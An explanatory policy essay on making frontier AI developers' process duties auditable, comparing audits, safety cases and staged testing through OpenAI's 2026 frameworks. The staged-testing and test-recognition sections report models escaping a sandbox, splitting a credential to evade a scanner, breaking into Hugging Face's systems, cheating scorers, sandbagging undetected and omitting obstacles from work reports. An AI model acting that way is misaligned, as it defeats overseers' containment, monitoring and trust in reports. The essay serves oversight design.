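# Process duties for frontier AI developers: safety cases and audits compared

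## What are process duties, audits and safety cases?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. Governments have begun to place legal duties on them, many of which concern what the company does rather than what its models cause. For example, a company may have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, write down how it will handle severe risks, and follow that plan. A process duty is a legal duty like these, to carry out a step or follow a procedure.

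A process duty has little effect unless someone outside the company can check whether the company met it, and a company can meet every duty and still have an unsafe model. Audits and safety cases, two forms of oversight much older than frontier AI, can help with these problems. In an audit, an independent examiner tests conduct or claims against stated criteria. In a safety case, the developer itself argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

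### Regulating a design, a result or a process

Regulators had to choose between kinds of duty long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted the options by whether they regulate a firm's planning, its actions or its outputs, which can include harms to others such as pollution, injuries and food poisoning. Technology-based rules apply to actions and specify the equipment or method. Performance-based rules apply to outputs. They might limit workers' exposure to a chemical, for example, and let the firm decide how to stay below the limit. Management-based rules apply to planning and require the firm to study its own hazards, choose controls, write procedures and check that they work. Most process duties are management-based, though a statute that specifies a test and when to run it is closer to a technology-based rule.

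In their analysis, performance rules are feasible only when the government can measure outputs, or at least a proxy that tracks them well, at tolerable cost. Technology rules are feasible only when firms resemble one another and their methods stay stable for a while, because otherwise an official can't choose one method that suits them all. Where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing, the remaining option is to regulate firms' planning, which has the advantage of leaving decisions to the people who know most about the hazards.

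American meat plants show how this works. Federal inspectors must by law be on site continuously to examine carcasses by sight and smell, but most microbes can't be detected that way. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required plants to run a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant maps its production, finds the points where it can control contamination, sets a limit for each, decides how often to check, and records what it did when a check failed. The department doesn't set the limits or approve the plan in advance, but its staff may read the plan and records afterwards and take their own samples.

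*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies this argument to AI. A regulator can hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same test as any other brake, but performance on any single task can't show that a general-purpose model is safe, and the model's uses multiply faster than anyone can write rules for them. The paper also allows narrow rules where the right response is obvious, in addition to a general duty to manage risk. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to point to a crisis line when a user asks for instructions for self-harm.

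They are writing about AI as a whole, from film recommendations to cancer screening, and part of the argument is weaker for frontier developers, who are few and resemble one another more than meat plants do. But frontier technology still changes within months, and the harms legislators fear most, such as a biological attack or a very large cyberattack, are rare. A government that waited to measure those harms would be too late. The case for process duties here therefore rests more on the speed of change and the rarity of the harms than on variety among developers.

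As evidence that the approach works, Coglianese and Crum cite falls in toxic air pollution in states with pollution-planning laws and in foodborne illness after the food rules were introduced, but they add that good results are never guaranteed. Much depends on whether the law makes firms plan, carry out their plans, or both. Coglianese and Lazer model this choice with four quantities: the cost of planning, $C_p$; the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, $M$, which it learns only after planning; the expected penalty for not planning, $P_1$; and the expected penalty for planning but not carrying out the plan, $P_2$. A firm that has a plan carries it out if $M > -P_2$, that is, if doing so costs it less than the penalty. It makes a plan if its expected payoff from that later choice, minus $C_p$, exceeds $-P_1$.

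If plans usually pay for themselves once made, a penalty for not planning is enough. Massachusetts took this approach when it required users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. If $M$ is negative, the regulator also needs $P_2$. But a firm that knows the government will hold it to its plan has less reason to plan well, and some reason to hide the costly options it discovered. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is probably the one in which government must enforce both planning and implementation.

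Anyone who writes rules for AI should worry about the same incentive, because a developer legally bound by its own promises has a reason to make them vague. This is why auditable duties matter. An auditable duty is a process duty worded so that an outsider can decide from records, tests or observation whether the developer met it. "Test the model adequately" is too vague to be auditable, but "Run the tests named in your published policy before release, and keep the logs" is auditable even if the tests are poor.

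### The parts of an audit

Many industries share the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an audit. *Audit*, a glossary entry by the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), gives that definition as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it fulfils the audit criteria. Accountants add a fourth part, a formal opinion at the end.

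Audit criteria are what the auditor compares the evidence against. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allows them to be a published standard, a statute or the organisation's own policies. ERA's *Audit evidence* defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and that somebody can verify. An engineer's statement that the team ran a test on 3 March qualifies because somebody can check it against the logs, whereas her statement that the team cares about safety hardly qualifies.

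Auditors must be independent, but ISO requires only that they not be responsible for what they audit. A company's own staff can therefore carry out an audit (a first-party audit), as can a customer (second-party) or an outside body (third-party). Anyone who doubts the company's word will want a third-party audit.

Most misreadings of an audit concern the auditor's opinion. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), the international accounting standard for checking things other than past financial accounts, distinguishes two assurance levels, which are stated degrees of confidence that a reader may place in an audit's conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the company complied. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts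 a higher risk of error, and reports only whether they found anything suggesting that the company did not comply. If the auditor can support neither, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must disclaim a conclusion or resign. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for AI companies.

ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists a three-party relationship among the required elements of any such engagement. One party is responsible for the subject matter, another examines it, and the report is for a third, which is easy to forget when the company under audit pays the auditor.

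People loosely call several related activities audits. One is evaluation, which in AI means testing what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a practice network. An evaluation produces a measurement and doesn't require anyone to give an opinion on the company. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, to include measurements of organisations, and they warn against treating tests of a model as an assessment of the whole company. They say risk also comes from a company's hardware, its security and how it makes decisions, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

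An inspection is a direct examination of sites, systems, records or staff by someone with the authority to enter and ask questions. The meat inspectors have that authority, as do the federal and state environmental officials who may arrive unannounced at an American chemical site to check whether the firm has a proper risk plan and follows it. An outside assessor of a frontier developer is usually in a weaker position. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

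Finally, an audit can lead to certification, in which a body attests that an organisation meets a standard. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) mentions that the AI company Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for information security. The certificate is useful to a customer with confidential data, but it provides no evidence about whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

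### Did they follow the rules, and are the rules any good?

An audit of a frontier developer will often assess the company against its own safety framework, a written policy for assessing and reducing severe risks across all its frontier models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk. It also sets out when the company will test for them and what protections it will add if a model crosses one.

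Homewood and colleagues distinguish between whether a company follows its safety framework and whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, are good enough for the risk. They call a check of the first a compliance review, and keep "audit" mainly for checks on legal obligations, which tend to be more formal. But a check against a framework can now also concern a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Here, "compliance audit" therefore means an independent check of whether a developer did what a law or its own safety framework says. An "adequacy review" is an independent judgement of whether the developer's measures are good enough, whatever its framework says.

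A company can pass the audit and still fail the review, and the frameworks differ enough for this to matter in practice. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. An auditor who checks two companies against their own frameworks may hold one to a commitment that the other never made, so two clean reports would not show that the companies are equally careful.

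Compliance audits are easier to do than adequacy reviews, which counts in their favor. The criteria are written down, so two competent auditors who see the same records should mostly agree. An adequacy reviewer has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the measures achieve it, and for frontier AI there is little settled science on either. That makes the review harder to defend against a company that disagrees with it, but the question of whether the measures are adequate remains.

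### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. They divide it into four parts, and sketch what each might hold for a chatbot open to the public. (They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would suffice.)

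- **Scope** is the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and a second AI watches for abuse and alerts staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model. Beyond that margin the developer must write a new case.
- **Objectives** are what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough. The sketch rules out a yearly probability of $10^{-7}$ or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
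- **Arguments** are the claims that together lead to the objectives. Here the main claim is that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries, and the developer breaks this down into specific abilities that the model lacks.
- **Evidence** is what supports the claims: evaluation results, reports from outsiders who attacked the system to find weaknesses, the views of experts on where to draw the lines, and forecasts of how much later improvements could add.

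No feasible number of tests could directly show a probability of one in ten million. A safety case therefore needs an argument that connects the test results to the objective. Good test results alone are not a safety case, and neither is a list of good practices followed. Buhl and colleagues insist that the conclusion must be about an outcome, and that the reader should presume the system unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. In limited assurance, by contrast, an auditor may issue a clean report because nothing bad turned up.

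The developer usually writes the safety case before a major decision, somebody reviews it, and it then goes to whoever decides, perhaps a board or a regulator. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that in established safety engineering practice in other industries, the case lasts from the start of development until the system's owners take it out of service, rather than serving only one decision.

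A safety framework covers the company and all its frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one context. They also differ in what the developer must prove. A developer could base its safety case on its framework by showing that the new model stays below every threshold, but Buhl and colleagues point out that it must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough. In a safety case, the developer is therefore the first to address both whether the model complies with the framework and whether the framework is adequate.

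An audit is a check by an outsider, whereas a safety case is an argument by the developer, so an auditor can audit a safety case and a developer can cite an audit report as evidence in one. Accountants call auditing somebody else's assessment an attestation engagement. Another party measures the subject matter, and the auditor concludes whether the result is free from material misstatement. Applied to a safety case, this works well for claims like "we ran these tests and obtained these scores". It works much less well for "and therefore the system is safe enough", because an audit needs suitable criteria and nobody has agreed on criteria for that step. That step has to be judged in an adequacy review.

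### A developer with a week and a month

Suppose a developer has finished training a model that is strong at finding software vulnerabilities. This skill is as useful for repairing software as for breaking into it. The developer plans to start using the model internally in a week and release it to the public in a month. Its published safety framework sets a threshold for cyber capability and calls for an evaluation before release.

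The evaluation will show roughly how strong the model is. A compliance auditor would check whether the developer ran it on time and as the framework describes, and whether the developer acted on the result. But if "release" in the framework means public release, the auditor may find nothing wrong in the first three weeks of internal use, even though the model is already working on the company's own systems. An adequacy reviewer would probably start with the framework's failure to require the evaluation before internal use. An inspector could visit on the eighth day and check who is using the model and what it can reach.

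Real frameworks vary in when they require safeguards. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes requires them before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and during development for a model at the "Critical" level. Under similar rules, when a developer must have safeguards in place depends largely on which level the model has reached and whether a week of internal use counts as deployment.

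A safety case for this developer would need two parts, one for internal use and one for the public release, because staff on company machines and strangers on the internet create different risks. For internal use, the developer would have to argue from access and containment, covering who may run the model, what the model can reach and who monitors it. For the public release, it would have to argue that its safeguards hold against people who try to get round them. Neither part could rest on the argument in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues that the model is too weak to do serious harm.

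## Which duties before release can be audited?

The developer in the last example had promised an evaluation "before release", and an auditor could not fault its first three weeks of internal use because nobody had defined the word. A duty can come apart like this at seven points, so anyone who drafts or audits one can ask seven questions about it:

- Who must act? A named officer or committee can sign a report and answer for it later, which is harder to arrange for "the company".
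- What triggers the duty? It may be a date, a stage of development or a test score, but two people with the same records should agree on whether it happened.
- What exactly must the person do?
- What standard must the result meet, and did somebody fix that standard beforehand?
- What record must the work leave?
- What is the deadline?
- Who may grant an exception, on what grounds, and what must they write down when they do?

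OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, does fairly well on most of these. The duty to test applies to any new or changed deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that no existing report on safeguards covers, including powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model, with warning levels fixed in advance. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The framework's rule for exceptions lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer.

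The trigger and the standard are harder to audit. The committee decides whether an ambiguous case counts as covered. It also uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not just the scores, to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An auditor could confirm that the committee met and read the scores, but would have no basis for saying that its decision was wrong.

Dates can also make a duty hard to audit. Under the same framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that match that level. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra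 did meet the threshold and reported that the company had restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. This isn't evidence of a breach, but to judge whether OpenAI complied, an auditor would have to settle which date triggered the duty, what counts as "further development", and when the company finished specifying the Critical standard. The auditor would also have to establish which text applied, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

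OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, is looser. Risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life. OpenAI estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable", and a model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for further development, though the sentence doesn't specify who approves it. A much better duty requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding. If the framework also required a named signatory and a deadline, an auditor could check this duty quite easily.

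### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose a law told the developer in the example to "assess and mitigate serious risks". The developer could satisfy almost any reading of this with a meeting and a memo. An auditable version might read:

> Before any employee uses a new frontier model for work other than testing it, and again before anyone outside the company gets access, the head of safety must complete a risk report on that version of the model. The report must list each way in which the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For each of these, staff must run the tests named in the company's published framework and score them by a rule filed before the first run. If a score reaches the framework's threshold, nobody may start using the model until the safeguards listed for that threshold have passed their own tests. The report must give the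 reasons for accepting the remaining risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The safety committee must approve or reject the report in writing at least three days before access begins. Only the chief executive may grant an exception. The chief executive must do so in writing, with reasons, before access begins, and must send the exception to the regulator within 72 hours. The company must keep the report and every test log for five years.

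The harm figures are the ones OpenAI uses in its Frontier Governance Framework. The numbers of days and years are arbitrary, but the clause needs a number in each place.

This would change the developer's schedule. It wanted to start internal use in a week, so the committee would have to decide by the fourth day, and the testers would have to finish before that. That leaves the testers very little time to find out how well a model attacks software. The developer could postpone internal use or start testing unfinished versions during training. Either would be better than letting staff use an untested model for three weeks.

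An auditor checking this clause would ask for:

- the framework in force on each date, with its history of changes;
- the list of threats, including those that staff considered and dropped;
- the test plan and scoring rule, with proof of when somebody filed them;
- a digital fingerprint of the version that staff tested and of the version that people used, to show that they match;
- complete logs of every run, including failed, abandoned and repeated ones, with the tools, settings and computing budget;
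- the signed report, the committee's minutes and any dissent;
- access logs that show when the first employee used the model for ordinary work;
- every exception, with its reasons.

The fingerprints and logs matter because published scores change. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. The same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends, and had put new results in an appendix. Open corrections are good practice, but an auditor who arrives later needs to know which scores the people who approved the release saw.

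Even with all these records, whether the company chose the right threats remains a matter of judgement. OpenAI's own documents differ on which threats to cover and how much harm counts. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion from that framework in 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets its threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An auditor can check whether OpenAI applied each set of criteria correctly, but not which set is right.

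An auditor can also verify how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, but can't show that nobody could have got more out of it. Better tools, more computing time or a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests can all raise a score. METR lists this effort, called full elicitation, among the common elements of developers' frameworks, but describes what the companies offer there as "intentions". OpenAI commits to testing with its strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses, and it still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

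Competent testers got very different results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's own biological tests found very little progress over GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside tester, found some gains and some losses, and two experts thought the model weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back. Even if he is wrong, the disagreement is a reason not to base a decision on one team's score.

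The last question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Path to Astra* reports that in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor with access could rerun those tests and check the figure. Whether the other 8.5% is tolerable depends on how many people will try, how much damage one success could do, and how often the other safeguards catch what the model lets through. Somebody has to judge whether OpenAI was reasonable to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

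### Testing at each stage

A single evaluation before release comes too late to prevent problems inside the company, and it misses behaviour that appears only in ordinary use. Staged testing addresses both problems by testing the model at several points from training to full release and requiring it to pass a review before each new stage.

OpenAI ran into the second problem in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed several kinds of failure, which staff then saw during limited, monitored use. In one internal exercise, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's chat system, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted them on a public website. In another case,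 it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Dividing external deployment further, into limited and full release, helps an auditor.

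During training, staff can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way, to see how the unfinished model behaves and whether its sandbox can contain it. OpenAI now keeps frontier training off the live internet and has its strongest models try to break out. It adopted these measures after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Help Net Security reported that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) until it had "more evidence of alignment". An auditor couldn't check that condition without knowing how much evidence, and what kind, would be enough.

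By November, OpenAI had a condition that an auditor could check more easily. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Before the model produces output for a job, the computing system looks up the job's number and refuses the job if it isn't authorised. An auditor could compare the list of jobs with the list of approvals, though this wouldn't show whether the safety cases are any good.

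The risks change when internal use begins. Employees can then let the model reach the wider internet, company chat, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass new "blocking" alignment evaluations before this stage, then restricted its use for a period before giving more staff access to it as a coding agent. An auditor can check the order of these events. The size of the restricted group and the pass mark would also have to be in writing.

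OpenAI is less clear about who must do the review. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a review is compulsory but OpenAI can choose who does it, an auditor may find that a project team reviewed its own model without breaking any rule. On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying that their initial work covers models during training and internal use, with access to checkpoints and training data. The agreements bring in outsiders before release but don't obviously give them power to stop a model from advancing.

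Limited release gives some outsiders access while the developer watches what they do. OpenAI combined this stage with full release for Astra. It released the model broadly on 3 September, but had planned to give the advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. That makes sense, since most customers don't need a model that writes working attacks. But *Path to Astra* gives no test result or date as a condition for the wider access. An auditable version might require 30 days without a serious incident, or a fixed number of hours of attacks by outsiders, and name the person who checks.

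Before full release, testing should cover the complete product with its safeguards, because that is what the public will use. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. An auditor can check each of these steps, including whether the leadership overruled the group.

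A review at this stage can stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). Holding back a finished flagship model during a commercial race is expensive, so this is evidence that OpenAI's safety reviews can change a decision.

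OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is much weaker evidence that it had an auditable pass mark. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have been better than GPT-6.1 on this point and good enough overall. But without a pass mark that OpenAI set before it tested either model, an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the company's standard or the company changed it.

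### Why the scoring rule must come first

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. A tester could count a cheated run as a failure or a success, or throw it out. Depending on how METR counted cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

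Suppose a framework required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The same test runs would put GPT-5.6 Sol well below the threshold under one rule for scoring cheating and well above it under the others. A developer that picked the rule after seeing the results would be deciding whether the safeguards applied, perhaps without any bad intent, since there are reasons for each rule. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work will exclude the cheating, while someone worried about attacks on computer systems might reasonably count it, because getting around the scorer is a related skill.

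METR was right to publish all three numbers, since readers learn more from the range than from any one of them. But a legal duty must specify one number, or a rule for choosing among several, before the first run. The cautious default for dangerous abilities is to act on the highest credible figure. The drawback is that this will sometimes delay a harmless model.

An auditor also needs to know exactly which test the developer ran. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives a figure of 48% for a test informed by the same incident. Astra scored zero in both. The two figures might come from different tests, or from different versions or scorings of one test, and someone trying to reproduce the result would have to find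 out which.

A fixed rule can also prove to be a bad one, so developers need a way to change it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, which usually means that test material was in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A law that banned any change to the listed tests would have discouraged this. A better law would let developers replace a test at any time, as long as they also run the old one, report both results, and record who asked for the change and when.

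### When a model recognises the test

Filing the rule in advance stops the developer from adjusting the score afterwards, but it doesn't stop a model from behaving differently because it detects that it is being tested. Such a model might keep within its permissions during an evaluation and ignore them in real use. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

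Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when it was set to reason at length, according to Forkast, a trade news site. Mowshowitz, citing GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, reports that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaved differently because of it. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI had no comparable evidence of Astra doing this unprompted, and the model broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor in most tests.

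These figures probably understate the problem. Testers usually detect recognition by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised a section on models that reason about how they will be graded or monitored, to stress that the measurements cover only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. The company also added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

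Astra's score of zero on the Hugging Face tests is harder to interpret as a result. The model may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognised the test. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. That claim goes beyond the public evidence, but repeating the same test can't rule it out. A second team can confirm that the first measured correctly, but if the model recognises the test both times, both teams will get the same misleading score.

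Some duties concerning test recognition, where a model notices that it is being tested, can still be audited. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning which recommended that developers track test recognition and set specific blocking thresholds for it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A duty could go further and bar a developer from relying on any safety test in which the model showed recognition in more than a fixed share of runs. An auditor could check this from transcripts. However, developers would then have a reason to train models to stop mentioning tests, which would lower the measured rate of recognition without changing the models' behaviour. The guidelines partly guard against this by hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that reward the model during training, and an auditor could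 check that too.

Tests that look more like ordinary work should also help. OpenAI tested Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. How closely that simulation resembled real use is again a matter of judgement.

### Does auditable wording reward paperwork?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles for regulating frontier AI. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which practices work, but they cost more to enforce. Because the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and many safety practices are new, the paper recommends that governments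 start with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, build up expertise quickly, and probably move towards rules over time.

OpenAI's long-running model is a good example for the critics. The existing evaluations didn't cover its failures, so an auditor who checked only whether staff had run the listed tests could have written a clean report just before the model broke out of its sandbox. A longer checklist would have helped only if somebody had already thought of the failure. Record-keeping also takes up the time of the engineers who might have thought of it.

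But a duty can be precise about who decides, when, and what they must write down, while leaving the choice of tests to the developer. The clause drafted above names no tests, so the developer could replace all its evaluations next month, as long as it did so openly and before the runs that counted. This avoids much of the problem of outdated rules, because procedures such as filing a scoring rule in advance change far more slowly than tests do.

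Under a vague duty, such as managing risks "appropriately", a company will still write reports, but an outsider will have less to compare them with. The close supervision that Schuett and colleagues want also depends on records, since a supervisor can hardly judge whether testers tried hard enough without seeing what they tried. Limited access, monitoring and a pause caught the long-running model, and a law can require all three in auditable terms. It can also require developers to turn each serious failure into a new test before they restore access, as OpenAI did.

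Critics are right that passing a compliance audit is weak evidence that a developer's tests were good. If a regulator treated a pass as proof of safety, developers would have a strong incentive to keep the tests easy. The table therefore separates duties an auditor can verify from those that need an adequacy review. Some duties need more than one kind of check, and the table lists each of these under the check that matters most.

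| Duty before release | How an outsider can check it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the listed tests before internal use and before release | From records | Test logs and access logs |
| File the scoring rule before the first run | From records | A timestamp that staff can't alter |
| Test the version that people will use | From records | Matching digital fingerprints |
| Get a named reviewer's approval before each stage | From records | Signed decisions, minutes and dissents |
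| Justify every exception in writing | From records | The exceptions, compared with access logs |
| Report capability scores accurately | By repeating a test | The same model version, settings, tools and scoring rule |
| Show how often the safeguards stop known attacks | By repeating a test | The full product and the original attacks |
| Show that the sandbox resists known ways out | By repeating a test | A copy of the sandbox and the earlier escape attempts |
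| Choose the right threats | By judgement | Experts on the harms, and the list of rejected threats |
| Draw out the model's full ability | By judgement | Records of the effort, and a second team with its own methods |
| Show that good behaviour in tests carries over to real use | By judgement | Evidence of test recognition, and monitoring of limited use |
| Accept the remaining risk | By judgement | The written justification, and somebody with authority to reject it |

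## How can standing procedures be inspected and enforced?

Most of the duties in that table arise once for each model or stage, but standing procedures apply every day. They include keeping a test environment closed, monitoring the AI agents inside it, and responding to alerts. A report signed in March is no evidence that anyone answered an alert in July. The best-known safety failures of 2026, in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of closed tests and into other organisations' systems, were mostly failures of standing procedures.

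### Six procedures and the records they leave

| Procedure | Records it leaves | What an inspector would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating test environments | Network settings, and logs of blocked and successful connections | Traffic to any address outside the approved list |
| Limiting access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) | A list of people with access, and a log of each copy | Access that nobody needs any more |
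| Monitoring agents | A list of monitored jobs, the flags raised, and the monitor's settings | Jobs that ran without a monitor |
| Responding to alerts | The times of each alert, reply and decision | Alerts that somebody closed without giving a reason |
| Controlling changes | A request and an approval for each change of settings | Changes with no request behind them |
| Stopping work | The duty roster, and a log of each pause and restart | People on duty who lack the technical permission to pause a job |

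An inspector usually learns most by comparing records that two systems produced for different reasons. A computing cluster lists every job to allocate its machines, and the monitoring system lists the jobs it monitors. Any job that appears only on the cluster's list ran without monitoring. A responder's note that an alert was harmless is much weaker evidence, because the same person made the decision and wrote the record.

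Some records will be missing for innocent reasons. When OpenAI announced its new research rules on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it wrote that it was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. An inspector who arrived that week would probably have found unintentional gaps in the logs.

The authority to stop work leaves less evidence than other standing procedures. If nobody paused a job all year, it may be that nothing went wrong, or that staff were afraid to pause one. An inspector can test this authority by asking the engineer on duty to pause a harmless job, and can ask what happened to the last person who paused a real one.

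### Working through OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The August post also contains a standing procedure specific enough to inspect. In OpenAI's monitoring, small detectors check a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to AI investigators with more computing power, which read the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

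The monitoring requirement covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

The best thing about this rule is that work stops when staff are unsure. Engineers who want to carry on must show that the alert is false, whereas most workplaces put the burden of proof on the person who wants to stop. The wording should be stronger, though, since OpenAI only "aims" to send the alert in time and only "expects" the pause, where a regulator would write "must" for both.

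To check compliance, an inspector would need:

- the cluster's list of jobs, with the model and tools that each one used;
- the monitoring system's raw output, including flags that never became alerts, and its settings at the time;
- the paging service's record of whom it called and when they answered;
- each decision to clear an alert, with the person's name and the evidence;
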